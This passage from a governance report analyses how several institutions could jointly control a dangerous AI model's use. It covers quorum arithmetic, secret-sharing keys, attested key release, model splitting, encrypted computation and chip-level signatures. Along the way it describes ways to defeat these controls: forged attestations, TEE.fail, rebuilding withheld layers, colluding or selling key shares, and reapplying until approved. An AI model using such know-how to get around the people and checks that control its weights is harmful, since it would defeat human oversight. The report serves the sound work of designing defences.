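| Rule | False approval | False refusal | Approvers needed to corrupt it | Approvers needed to block it | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 10% | 10% | 1 | 1 | 1 hour |
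| 2-of-2 | 1% | 19% | 2 | 1 | 1.5 hours |
| 2-of-3 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2 | 2 | 0.83 hours |
| 3-of-5 | 0.86% | 0.86% | 3 | 3 | 0.78 hours |
| 4-of-5 | 0.046% | 8.1% | 4 | 2 | 1.28 hours |
| 5-of-5 | 0.001% | 41% | 5 | 1 | 2.28 hours |

Adding a second approver with a veto cuts false approvals to a tenth but nearly doubles false refusals. A 3-of-5 rule reduces both kinds of error, because each requires three approvers to make a mistake. Requiring all five to approve makes false approvals extremely rare, but two in five legitimate requests are then refused.

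The best quorum depends on how much more harm a false approval does than a false refusal. If 10 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous, moving from 3-of-5 to 4-of-5 would prevent about 0.08 false approvals per 1,000 requests and cause about 72 more false refusals. That is worthwhile only if one false approval does more harm than about 900 false refusals. Moving from 4-of-5 to 5-of-5 is worthwhile only if one false approval does more harm than about 72,000 false refusals.

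Exporting the weights of a model that could help someone start a pandemic might justify even the strictest rule, but a search on an isolated copy of the grid's software probably would not. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic, suggesting simple majorities for lower-risk, reversible decisions and larger majorities for more consequential ones that may be irreversible.

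These calculations assume that every approver judges the request honestly. If the developer wants to search the grid's software for its own purposes, its approval is certain, and under the 2-of-3 rule it needs only one of the two outsiders to make a mistake. The chance of that is 1 − 0.9² = 19%, almost twice the chance with a single outside approver. Developers should therefore have no vote on their own requests. Requiring both outsiders to agree would reduce false approvals to 1%, though 19% of legitimate requests would then fail.

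Applicants could also get round the quorum by applying repeatedly. If approvers judged the same dangerous request afresh ten times, the chance of at least one approval under 3-of-5 would rise from 0.86% to about 8%. Approvers should see every earlier refusal, and anyone who reapplies should have to explain what has changed.

### When approvers make the same mistake

The most doubtful part of the calculation is the assumption that approvers err independently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that checks which share a model, a data source or a mistaken assumption may fail together. Five approvers who rely on the developer's test report could all miss the same danger, as could five who ask the same AI model to review code. Critch and Krueger also point to groupthink, in which members of a committee come to share its prevailing view.

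Suppose the five approvers effectively share one judgement in 20% of cases and decide independently in the rest. When they share a judgement, the chance of a false approval is 10%, the same as for a single approver. Under 3-of-5, the overall rate is

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 0.86% ≈ 2.7%

This is about three times the rate with full independence. Raising the quorum hardly helps, because the approvers' shared mistakes alone let through about 2% of dangerous requests. Even 5-of-5 would wrongly approve about that share, and it would refuse about 35% of legitimate requests. Adding more approvers of the same kind would not bring false approvals below 2% either.

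Making the approvers less alike would be more useful. One approver could run its own tests while another examined the company's records, and those who used AI could use models from different developers. Each could also record a provisional decision before discussing the request with the others, so that they did not all simply follow the first confident speaker.

Extra approvers can also make decisions worse if they lack the competence to judge requests. If a well-disguised request fooled each approver 60% of the time, independently of the others, a 3-of-5 rule would let it through about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for a single approver.

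### Corruption and obstruction

If a request needs approval from *k* of *n* approvers, someone would have to bribe, threaten or deceive *k* of them to force a dangerous request through, or *n* − *k* + 1 to block a legitimate one. These two numbers add up to *n* + 1, so with a fixed number of approvers, raising *k* makes the scheme harder to corrupt but equally easier to obstruct. Under 5-of-5, a corrupt leader would need all five approvers, but any one of them could hold up every request until they got something in return.

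Having even a few corrupt approvers is also dangerous. If two of five approvers had secretly agreed to approve everything, a bad request would pass a 3-of-5 rule if any of the other three made a mistake. The false approval rate would rise from 0.86% to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Under a 4-of-5 rule it would be 2.8%, because at least two of the three honest approvers would have to be wrong. A higher quorum is therefore safer when nobody is sure that every approver is honest.

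Adding approvers can make a scheme harder both to corrupt and to obstruct. Moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5 approvals raises the number of approvers needed to do either from two to three. But the extra approvers have to be separate institutions that meet the same tests, and there may not be many of those.

Designers need to decide who must approve, as well as how many approvals to require. Three agencies of one government could satisfy a 3-of-5 rule, so the rule might also require approval from at least one body outside that government. The United Nations Security Council similarly combines a quorum with vetoes. A substantive resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no vote against from any of the five permanent members. Giving approvers a veto carries a risk, since the permanent members have often used theirs to protect themselves and their allies.

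### Waiting for replies

A higher quorum also takes longer to reach. Suppose each approver's reply time follows an exponential distribution with an average of one hour, independently of the others, and that everyone who replies approves. Under this distribution, an approver who has not yet replied is expected to take another hour, however long the applicant has already waited. With five approvers at work, the first reply arrives after 1/5 of an hour on average. Four approvers then remain, so the second reply takes another 1/4 of an hour on average, and the third another 1/3.

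- 3-of-5: 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 ≈ 0.78 hours
- 5-of-5: 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1 ≈ 2.28 hours

On these assumptions, 3-of-5 is faster than waiting for one particular approver, because the two slowest replies don't matter. Under 5-of-5, the wait between the fourth reply and the fifth averages an hour. An average reply time of an hour is optimistic for a review that might involve new tests, but the total waits scale in proportion to it. If replies took a week on average, 3-of-5 would take about five and a half days and 5-of-5 about sixteen.

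Averages also understate the difference in bad cases. If each approver takes an hour to reply on average, a request under 5-of-5 has about a 9% chance of waiting more than four hours, compared with less than 0.01% under 3-of-5. If one approver could not reply, perhaps because of an attack on its network, the average wait under 3-of-5 would rise only to about 1.08 hours, while a 5-of-5 request would never get through. A unanimous scheme therefore needs deputies. They need to meet the same tests as the approvers they replace, because otherwise an applicant could wait until the strictest approver was away.

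## Enforcing approval with divided cryptographic keys

A contract that requires outside approval does not physically stop a company from running its own model. If the developer started the grid search after the cybersecurity agency and the safety institute both refused, the agency could go to court, but by then the model might already have listed the flaws. Companies' internal approval rules for access to model weights have the same weakness.

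Cryptography could make the rule much harder to break. The developer would encrypt the model's weights, making them useless without a key, and no single party would have the whole key. To run the model without approval, the developer would need the other parties' shares of the key, a flaw in the system or an unencrypted copy of the weights. Dividing the key to a frontier model among separate institutions is still a proposal, but most of the necessary components exist.

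### Shamir's secret sharing

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, every group of five must lack the key to some lock that the other six can all open. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys. Shamir's method gives each person a single number instead.

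The method divides a secret number, such as an encryption key, into *n* shares. Any *k* shares are enough to recover the secret, while *k* − 1 reveal nothing about it. For a 2-of-3 rule, the shares are three points on a straight line, because it takes two points to determine a line.

Suppose the secret is 7. The calculation uses arithmetic modulo 11, in which numbers start again from 0 after 10, much as hours start again on a clock, so 13 becomes 2. Whoever creates the shares picks a random slope, here 3, which gives the line

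*f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x* (mod 11)

The secret is the line's value at *x* = 0, and each approver receives a different point:

- the developer gets (1, 10), since 7 + 3 = 10;
- the cybersecurity agency gets (2, 2), since 7 + 6 = 13, which is 2;
- the safety institute gets (3, 5), since 7 + 9 = 16, which is 5.

If the secret is *s* and the slope is *m*, the developer's share is *s* + *m* and the agency's is *s* + 2*m*. Doubling the developer's share and subtracting the agency's cancels the slope and leaves the secret:

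2 × 10 − 2 = 18 = 7 (mod 11)

From its own share, the developer knows only that *s* + *m* = 10. The slope would be 10 if the secret were 0, or 6 if it were 4. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the slope was random, so all eleven remain as likely as they are to someone without a share. Anyone could guess this toy secret within eleven tries, but a real key might be any of 2<sup>256</sup> numbers, and no amount of computing power could extract any information about it from one share.

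Higher quorums use curves. A 3-of-5 rule uses a parabola because three points determine one. In general, a quorum of *k* uses a polynomial of degree *k* − 1.

The approvers can also replace their shares without changing the key, by choosing a new line through the same secret. With a slope of 5, the three shares become 1, 6 and 0. A thief with the developer's old share and the agency's new one would calculate 2 × 10 − 6 = 14, which is 3 modulo 11, not 7. Shamir recommends changing shares often so that a thief can't collect them over several years. The approvers have to destroy the old shares, since any two from the same set still give the key.

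One person can hold several shares, so fewer people may be needed than shares. In one of Shamir's examples, a company requires three shares to sign a check but gives its president three, so the president can sign alone. An AI developer could set up a similar scheme and describe it as requiring three approvals. Outsiders would need to check who holds each share as well as how many shares are required.

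### Approving without assembling the key

Something has to combine the shares before anyone can decrypt the weights. If the developer's server does this for the first approved search, the developer has the whole key and can run the model again without approval. Shamir suggested a device that makes a temporary copy of the key and later destroys it, but the approvers would have to trust the device to destroy the copy.

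A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that stores a key and uses it internally. An operator can ask it to decrypt or sign something, and it accepts only requests that meet set rules. The data security company Fortanix (2025) announced a system with the chip maker NVIDIA in which such a module controls the release of keys for AI models.

This moves the problem to whoever sets the rules. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, warns that anyone who can edit a key service's access policy can in effect decrypt the weights. A thief who hijacked one administrator's account might need only a simple edit to that policy. Changing the policy should therefore require at least as many approvals as running the model.

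Threshold signatures let approvers authorise an action without assembling a key. A digital signature normally comes from one party's private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) describes threshold schemes, in which several parties compute the signature together without combining the private key in any one place. They can also generate the key jointly, so that nobody ever has all of it.

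A toy example shows how this is possible. Suppose that signing a message means multiplying it by the secret, modulo 11. With the secret 7, the signature on the message 6 is 42, which is 9. The developer multiplies its share by 6 and gets 60, which is 5. The agency does the same and gets 12, which is 1. Combining these results as before gives the correct signature, although neither party calculated the secret:

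2 × 5 − 1 = 9 (mod 11)

This version would be useless in practice because anyone who saw the message and the signature could divide one by the other to find the secret. Real schemes use mathematics that makes this calculation infeasible.

A threshold signature applies to only one message, so the approvers could sign a permit that names the task, the software and an expiry date. This would give the developer proof of permission without a lasting key. Two ordinary signatures would also work and, unlike a standard threshold signature, would show which approvers had signed. A threshold signature is more useful when the system that checks the permit accepts only one signature.

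Standards for threshold cryptography are at an early stage. By late October 2026, NIST had listed 60 preliminary proposals for threshold schemes and related tools, including threshold versions of digital signatures meant to resist quantum computers. The full submissions were still to come.

### Attested key release

A signed permit cannot restrict a developer who can alter the software that checks it. Attestation addresses this by giving the approvers cryptographic evidence of which software a machine is running. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose memory even the machine's operating system cannot read. The hardware computes and signs a digital fingerprint of the software. Any change to the software changes the fingerprint.

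Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how to use this to protect a model's weights, and NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, part of the company's current guide for running proprietary models on customers' machines, describes a similar process. Neither design requires several institutions to agree. NVIDIA says that its design leaves the model's provider with "exclusive control of model weights". But it would be possible to add a permit from the approvers, and the grid search would then go as follows:

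1. The developer encrypts the weights. The approvers inspect the software that will run the model and record its fingerprint.
2. Two of the three approvers sign a permit for the search, naming the approved fingerprint and an expiry date.
3. The operator starts the software in a protected environment, and a key service sends it a fresh random number.
4. The machine returns signed evidence about its processor, AI chips and software. The evidence includes the random number, so nobody can reuse an old reply, and a temporary public key.
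5. The key service checks the evidence and the permit. It refuses if the evidence is out of date, the fingerprint is wrong or a security feature is switched off.
6. The key service encrypts the weights' key with the machine's temporary public key, so that only that machine can open it.
7. The software decrypts the weights in protected memory and runs the search. The key service logs the release of the key, and the software logs how the engineers use the model.

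The permit's expiry date has to be enforced separately. The key service can refuse to release the key a second time, but it can't take back a key that the machine already has. The approved software would have to erase the key when the permit ended, and it could not rely on a clock that the operator might turn back. The software could instead request a newly signed confirmation every hour and stop if none arrived.

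The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a demonstration of such an off-switch, built with the startup Mithril Security. The owner leased a model to an untrusted borrower, which ran the model on its own servers but could not read the weights. The owner received reliable reports of how much computing the borrower used and could shut the model down. The institute said the system was not necessarily ready for real use, because it ran on ordinary Intel processors and some hardware attacks still needed fixing. Some AI chips, such as NVIDIA's H100, now have protected environments of their own.

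In the steps above, whoever runs the key service could still release the key without a permit. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic favour running the service inside the protected environment, so the key never leaves it. A multi-party scheme could instead give each approver its own service holding one Shamir share of the key. Each service would check the machine's evidence separately and send its share encrypted, and the machine would combine the shares in protected memory. The developer would never see the key, and corrupting one service would not be enough to release it.

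Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service offline until someone needs it. This would be impractical for a public chatbot, but it suits an unrestricted variant that engineers run a few times a month.

### What the key does not control

A key lets someone run a model but does not limit what they use it for. Engineers with a permit for the grid search could use the model for something else unless the approved software prevented it.

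The privacy protections in these systems could make such misuse harder to notice. In NVIDIA's design, the customer decides what to log, and the model's provider sees neither the questions nor the answers. A hospital might want this privacy, but whoever approves a dangerous search would need logs that the customer could not switch off. Those logs might include the list of flaws, so the approvers would have to guard them as carefully as the model's weights.

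Encryption also doesn't protect copies made before it. Weights normally exist in readable form while a developer trains the model. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that even the owner might be unable to read the weights, and they give two ways to do this. The developer could train the model inside a protected environment, or secure the training servers and destroy the readable weights as soon as it has encrypted them. Destroying them is simpler, but the approvers would have to trust the developer's claim that no copy survived. The research organisation RAND also recommends regular backups, which would need the same encryption and division of the key.

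Both the unrestricted variant and the public version would need to be encrypted, because a developer with readable weights for the public version could fine-tune a new unrestricted variant. The public version also runs on far more machines. According to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a blog post by elsiejang1, Google's AI chips did not yet support this kind of protection, and Anthropic was using chips from Google and Amazon as well as NVIDIA. The post concludes that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre that runs them.

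### Trusting the chip maker and the software

Attestation shows that a machine is running the approved software, but not that the software is safe. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every party to be able to inspect the source code. Even then, the finished program might contain something that the source code does not. With a reproducible build, the agency and the institute can each compile the same source code, get an identical program and compare its fingerprint with the one the machine reports. They would still have to trust the compiler and any code from outside suppliers. If someone later found a flaw in the program, the approvers would have to remove its fingerprint from the approved list. Otherwise, an attacker could run the flawed version to access the weights.

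The chip maker is harder to check. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, warns that a manufacturer and a spy agency could together produce valid attestations for a fake protected environment, and that nothing in the design prevents this. It adds that they could not necessarily read the memory of a genuine environment already running. Under an approval scheme they might not need to, because approvers who accepted an innocent-looking request involving the fake machine would send it the key. Outsiders would struggle to detect such a fake, since most of NVIDIA's system is closed to them, according to the security study *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. A head of state who could compel the chip maker to cooperate might therefore get round the quorum.

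Researchers have also broken attestation without a manufacturer's help. SecurityWeek describes an attack called TEE.fail, in which researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology extracted the keys that sign attestations by placing a device between a computer's processor and its memory. An attacker with these keys could run AI work without protection while appearing to have it. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reported in November that a malicious cloud host could forge attestations on some systems with AMD processors.

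TEE.fail requires physical access to the server. That is a greater concern here than for a cloud customer worried about hackers, because the developer is one of the parties the scheme is supposed to restrain and may own the building where the server is kept. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists physical attacks and corrupt key-release administrators among the threats its design does not protect against. The approvers might need to keep the machines in a building that the developer's staff could not enter alone.

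Attestation may also fail to show which machine is at the other end of a connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into a widely used way of setting up such connections. An attacker could present evidence from a genuine machine while diverting the data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented the attack. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes also proving which data centre a machine is in. It assumes an attacker who controls the machine's software but cannot physically reach it, so it would not protect against a developer with its own data centre.

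### Lost shares and colluding approvers

In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to cancel an election because it could not decrypt the votes. According to the association's explanation, quoted in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025), decryption required all three trustees' parts of the key, and one trustee had irretrievably lost theirs. The association decided to repeat the election under a rule requiring only two of the three parts. This protects against the loss of one part, but it lets two trustees collude to read individual votes, which the original rule was meant to prevent.

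An association that loses its key can hold another election, but a developer that lost the key to its only copy of a model might have to train the model again. That risk would strongly tempt the developer to keep an unencrypted spare, which would defeat the scheme. Shamir recommends setting *n* = 2*k* − 1, so that the owners can lose *k* − 1 shares and still recover the key. If one share were lost under a 2-of-3 scheme, the two remaining approvers could issue a new set, but if a second share were lost before they did, the model would be unrecoverable.

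Approvers might also sell their shares. For example, two approvers in a 3-of-5 scheme could put their shares into a program that reveals the key to any buyer who supplies a third share. With traceable secret sharing, testing the program can reveal whose shares it contains and provide proof for others, and the threat of exposure could deter the sale. But Goyal, Jain and Partap (2025) showed in *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* that sellers could easily build programs that defeated all the earlier tracing methods. They proposed stronger schemes, one of which relies on a very demanding form of cryptography.

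*Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Farràs and Guiot, 2026) removed the need for unproven cryptographic assumptions in one version of the problem and proved that tracing is impossible in a more general setting, where the program can store information between tests. Earlier schemes also assumed that all the shares were valid. Baghery, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025) addressed this by combining tracing with checks for dishonest participants.

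Tracing has a more basic limit in an approval scheme, because a group large enough to meet the quorum can recover the secret and leak it without leaving anything useful to trace. *Traceable Quantum Secret Sharing* (2026) therefore considers only smaller groups. Under the 2-of-3 rule, tracing could expose one approver who sold a share, but not two who assembled the key together. To make such collusion harder, each approver could keep its share in a hardware security module that released it only to an attested machine, so that the approver's staff never saw it.

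## Enforcing approval by splitting the model or locking the chips

A divided key controls only the decryption of the model's weights. After that, one machine has the whole model, and the approvers depend on its chip and software. Other designs would keep several parties involved for as long as the model runs, either by giving each a different part of the model or by having them compute on numbers that none of them can read. Another approach leaves the model unchanged but uses chips that don't work without the parties' signatures. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* covered splitting and computing on hidden numbers in its 2024 survey of shared control of models, and described the use of trusted hardware for shared control as still hypothetical.

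### Model splitting

Each layer of a neural network uses its weights to transform the numbers it receives from the layer before, then passes on the results, called activations. Martic and colleagues proposed giving different layers to different parties. In their example, Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the rest, so neither can run or train the model without the other. Alice runs the input through her layer and sends the activations to Bob, who finishes the calculation. During training, Bob also sends back corrections that Alice uses to adjust her layer.

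In the grid search, the developer might hold most of the model's layers and the cybersecurity agency the rest. The agency's server would help produce every token (a word or part of a word), so the agency could end the search at any time by switching the server off. If the key were divided instead, the agency would have to rely on the approved software to end the search.

This simple split is a 2-of-2 rule. For a 2-of-3 rule, the model could be cut into parts A, B and C, with the developer holding A and B, the agency B and C, and the safety institute A and C. Any two of these organisations would together have the whole model. But each would be missing only a third of it, which makes the missing part more tempting to rebuild.

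Splitting the model can also reveal the user's request. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes how someone who receives the activations can train a small model to turn them back into the user's text. If the agency held the later layers, it might reconstruct the power company's code. An approver may need to see that code anyway, but the power company should know that it is sharing the code.

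### The model completion problem

A split protects the model only if neither party can cheaply replace the part it lacks. Martic and colleagues call this the model completion problem: given the training data and some of a trained model's weights, how much training does it take to recover the original performance? They measure the difficulty as a ratio:

hardness(α) = cost of retraining to level α ÷ cost of first reaching level α

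α is the share of the original improvement that the attacker wants back. Suppose an untrained network mislabels every image and the trained one mislabels 40%. At α = 1 the attacker has to get errors back down to 40%, and at α = 0.5 only to 70%. A hardness of 0 means the missing part gives no protection, and a hardness of 1 means the attacker might as well train a new model. The definition assumes the attacker uses the fastest retraining method. Researchers can try only a few methods, so their measurements are upper bounds on the true hardness.

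They tested two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet50, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. They also tested three systems that learn by playing: A3C and Rainbow on Atari games, and IMPALA on tasks in a simulated 3D world. In each experiment they erased one layer, or one block of layers in ResNet50, and retrained the network. Both image classifiers needed about 40% of the original training to recover fully, and the figure was similar in many of the other settings. Partial recovery often took much less training.

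The number of missing weights hardly affected how hard the models were to repair, but the weights' type and position did. The game-playing systems were harder to repair because a damaged player no longer produced useful games to learn from. Rainbow was much easier to repair with records of games by the fully trained player. That is a bad sign for model splitting, since a developer would normally have extensive logs of its model's past behaviour.

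ResNet50 was also easier than AlexNet to restore to intermediate levels. It has skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so no single layer does all of a given job. Today's language models also have skip connections, but ResNet50 and AlexNet otherwise have little in common with a frontier model, and the 40% figure is now mainly of historical interest.

### Missing layers in language models

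Researchers have since removed layers from language models, mostly to make them cheaper to run, and their results are discouraging for model splitting. In *A Simple Linear Patch Revives Layer-Pruned Large Language Models*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025) removed five of the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights, and replaced them with a single matrix that rescales the activations. The model kept about 94% of its score on common-sense questions. Tuning the matrix on 5,000 text samples raised this to 95%. For a model of similar size, the tuning takes about half an hour on one chip.

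The test was easier than an attacker's task in some ways. Chen and colleagues removed the layers that changed the activations least, whereas approvers would withhold more important ones. Some of the questions have only two answers to choose from, so even a badly damaged model would score well above zero. Chen and colleagues also used activations and outputs from the complete model, though a developer with the layers on both sides of the agency's part could have recorded the same information during earlier approved runs.

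Choosing important layers may not help much if the attacker can retrain the model for one purpose. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) describes experiments that removed a quarter of a model's blocks and trained what remained on practice questions for each test. Even removing blocks at random sometimes gave competitive results. Such training doesn't restore the model's general ability, but someone who wants to attack a power grid may need only a narrow skill.

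An attacker can also start from something better than random numbers. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *All is Not Lost*, studied how to recover when computers fail during training and part of the model is lost. In Llama models with 124 million to 1.5 billion weights, they replaced a missing middle section with a weighted average of its two neighbours and continued training. On a 500-million-weight model, this worked much better than restarting the section from random numbers. Martic and colleagues had used random numbers, so their experiments may have made completion look harder than it is.

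The first and last sections are harder to replace because each has only one neighbour and does more specialised work. An approver should therefore ask for one of these rather than a middle section. But Blagoev and colleagues also found a way to recover the end sections by training their neighbours to take over. A developer that planned to evade the split could train its model that way from the start.

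### Parts that stop fitting together

Another attacker might collect every part of the model, but at different times. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026), from the company Pluralis Research, describes a defence against this, which is to change the parts regularly so that old ones do not work with new ones.

In a toy version, one party multiplies by 6 and the next by 2, so together they multiply by 12. They agree on a random number, say 5. The first party multiplies its 6 by 5 to get 30, and the second divides its 2 by 5 to get 0.4. The product is still 12, but a thief who combines the old 6 with the new 0.4 gets 2.4. The real method does this with large matrices, and the parties discard the random matrix after each change.

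Long and colleagues tried this method on language models with 0.5 billion and 1 billion weights. Ten thousand changes left the output practically the same, and a change every 30 seconds added about 3% to the running time. They then assembled the larger model from mismatched parts. Retraining it to a moderate standard of text prediction took at least 60% of the computing needed to reach that standard from scratch.

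The attacker in this test had every part of the model, but no two neighbouring parts matched, so the 60% does not mean that the completion problem has become harder since 2018. A developer under an approval scheme would have most of the model in matching form and would need to rebuild only the agency's layers. The method is more useful against an outsider who steals one party's files this month and another's next month. Long and colleagues tested it only in simulations on a single machine, and it depends on most participants being honest.

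Pluralis has a different purpose, which is to let many contributors train a model together and sell access to it without any of them being able to extract a usable copy. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) sets the target that extracting such a copy should take more computing than training from scratch. Long and colleagues warn that their design would stop people from inspecting or disabling the weights, and might help someone run a harmful service without fear of a takedown. An approval scheme should not copy this feature, because it needs a small number of known parties who can stop the model.

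### Computing on numbers nobody can read

Secure multi-party computation avoids the completion problem because no party has a readable part of the model. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) defines it as a method by which parties calculate a result together and learn nothing about each other's inputs beyond what the result reveals. The toy threshold signature in the previous section was a small example. To run a language model this way, the parties would divide every weight into shares.

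Multiplying a shared weight by a number everyone knows is easy, because each party multiplies its own share. After the first layer, however, the activations are secret too. Suppose a secret weight is *a* = *a*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub> and a secret activation is *b* = *b*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>, where the developer holds the first share of each and the agency the second. Their product is

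*ab* = *a*<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>2</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>*b*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>*b*<sub>2</sub>

The developer can calculate the first term alone, and the agency can calculate the last. Each of the two middle terms needs a number from both of them, so they have to exchange disguised messages. A large language model performs billions of multiplications for every token, and other steps, such as turning scores into probabilities, need more messages.

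Running a model split in this way is very slow. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that PUMA was the first system tested on a model with seven billion weights, and that it took about five minutes per token. At that speed, a 500-token answer would take almost 42 hours. PUMA uses three parties and assumes that all of them follow the procedure. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) gives about eight minutes per token for another system, BumbleBee, on ordinary processors. The same paper puts the overhead of a trusted execution environment, the protected hardware that attestation relies on, at less than 7%.

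Smaller models are much faster. *FuseFSS* (2026) reports a two-party system that processed 128 tokens with BERT-large in about three seconds, using one graphics chip for each party. BERT-large analyses text but does not write it, and has only a few hundred million weights. Each run needed about 37 gigabytes of specially prepared key material. Adding approvers makes the calculation slower. In *Federated Inference* (2026), a tiny model took 72 milliseconds with two parties and 268 with five, not counting network delays between them.

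Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers and get an encrypted result. Martic and colleagues point out that several parties could share the key to a model encrypted this way. The developer could then run the model on its own servers, but the answer would be unreadable until two of the three approvers helped decrypt it.

Researchers have made this kind of computation much faster. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported in September that Llama-3-8B took 366 seconds to process an encrypted 128-token prompt using their system, Themis, on one NVIDIA H100 chip. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported times of 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight, though the setup was not identical. These times cover processing the prompt but not generating an answer.

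Neither system shares control of the model. Fan and colleagues encrypt the user's text so that the server can't read it, but the server holds the weights unencrypted. Encrypting the weights as well would slow the computation, because most of the multiplications would then involve two encrypted numbers. Even with unencrypted weights, if the time grew in proportion to the model's size, a model 100 times larger would need more than two and a half hours on one chip to read about 100 words, and the grid's control software could run to millions of words.

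### Chips that wait for signatures

Controlling the chips avoids this slowdown, since the model runs normally once the job is approved. In the version that Sastry and colleagues described in 2024, a large job starts only when every party has signed it cryptographically. The developer might specify the program, the number of chips and the running time, and the chips would check the signatures against that description. This could cover training runs, when there are no finished weights to encrypt or divide, and it would apply to any model anyone tried to run on those chips.

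The hardware would have to recognise large jobs, but each chip handles only a small part of one. A company might therefore present a single training run as thousands of unrelated small jobs. A size limit would also miss some dangerous models. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* notes that smaller models can outperform larger ones after targeted training.

Sastry and colleagues' warning about the power of each veto holder applies especially to chips, because a refusal could also stop research unrelated to weapons or power grabs. A government that had to sign every large job could block a foreign competitor's medical model until it got a trade concession. Requiring only a quorum of signatures would prevent this, but it would sometimes allow a job that one party considered catastrophic.

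Buterin (2025), in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a much blunter control. Industrial-scale AI chips would keep running only with weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would work for every chip or none, so the bodies could not keep a favoured company running while stopping its rivals. Buterin wanted a way to cut the world's available AI computing by 90% or more for a year or two in an emergency. He would turn to this only if legal liability for harm from AI proved too weak.

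This is a pause button for the whole industry. It could not permit the power company's search while refusing someone else's attack, because both would run on chips with the same weekly signature. It also stops the chips when a body fails to reply for any reason. If each of the three bodies independently missed 0.1% of its weekly signatures, the chance of at least one worldwide shutdown in a year would be

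1 − 0.999<sup>3 × 52</sup> ≈ 14%

Under a 2-of-3 rule, the chance would be about 0.016%, but a worried body would then need a second body's support to stop the chips.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a study for the British research agency ARIA, proposes a more adaptable design. A "guarantee processor" attached to each AI chip would check the chip's work against a set of rules, and a secure enclosure would protect the chip and processor from tampering. Authorised parties could update the rules without replacing the hardware. One rule could limit the size of training runs, and another could require two current signatures before an unrestricted variant runs.

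Changing the rules should require at least as many approvals as the most dangerous action they govern, as with a key service's access policy. The design also depends on the makers of the processor and the enclosure, and it must resist break-in attempts by owners with plenty of time and money. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* called hardware mechanisms for such purposes largely unproven.

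### How the routes compare

The table includes the divided key from the previous section because the other routes have to improve on it to be worthwhile. Where no working system exists, the entries describe what the design would do.

| Route | What the parties must trust | Cost in speed | Readiness | What it controls | If one party withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided key with attestation | Chip maker, approved software and building | Under 7% for the protected hardware | Most components exist | Each release of the key | The others can continue if they still make up the quorum |
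| Model splitting | That nobody can cheaply rebuild the missing part | Little extra computing, but network delays for every token | Experiments on small models | Every token from the split model | The model stops unless others hold the same part |
| Multi-party computation | That too few parties collude to recover the weights | About five minutes per token at seven billion weights | Research prototypes | Every token from the shared model | Depends on how many shares the calculation needs |
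| Homomorphic encryption with a divided key | The encryption, and that no quorum colludes | 94.5 seconds on one chip to read 128 tokens at eight billion weights, even with readable weights | Prototypes protect prompts but not weights | Each decrypted answer | The others can decrypt if they still make up the quorum |
| Signatures for each large job | Chip maker, tamper protection and an honest job description | Waiting for signatures | Proposal | Each large job, whatever the model | No new large jobs if everyone must sign |
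| Weekly signatures | Chip maker, tamper protection and the signing bodies | None while signatures arrive | Proposal | All computing on the locked chips | All locked chips stop within about a week |
| Flexible guarantees | Guarantee processor, enclosure and whoever updates the rules | Depends on the rules | Design studies | One use or all computing, depending on the rules | Depends on the quorum in the rules |

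The divided key is the most practical choice for the grid search because it permits a single project and hardly slows the model down. Multi-party computation protects better against a dishonest chip maker, but each answer would take days, which is too long for the engineers. Splitting the model would add an independent off-switch if the agency also held part of it, though this should not be the only barrier. Chip signatures are better suited to training runs, where the other methods help least.

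### Open models and chips already sold

Splitting or encrypting a model works only if nobody outside the scheme has a complete, readable copy. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model has such a copy, and dividing the developer's copy afterwards does not affect theirs. The developer could publish a safer version, but nobody would have to switch to it. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) adds that access to the weights helps attackers find methods that work, and that repairing a model robustly is expensive.

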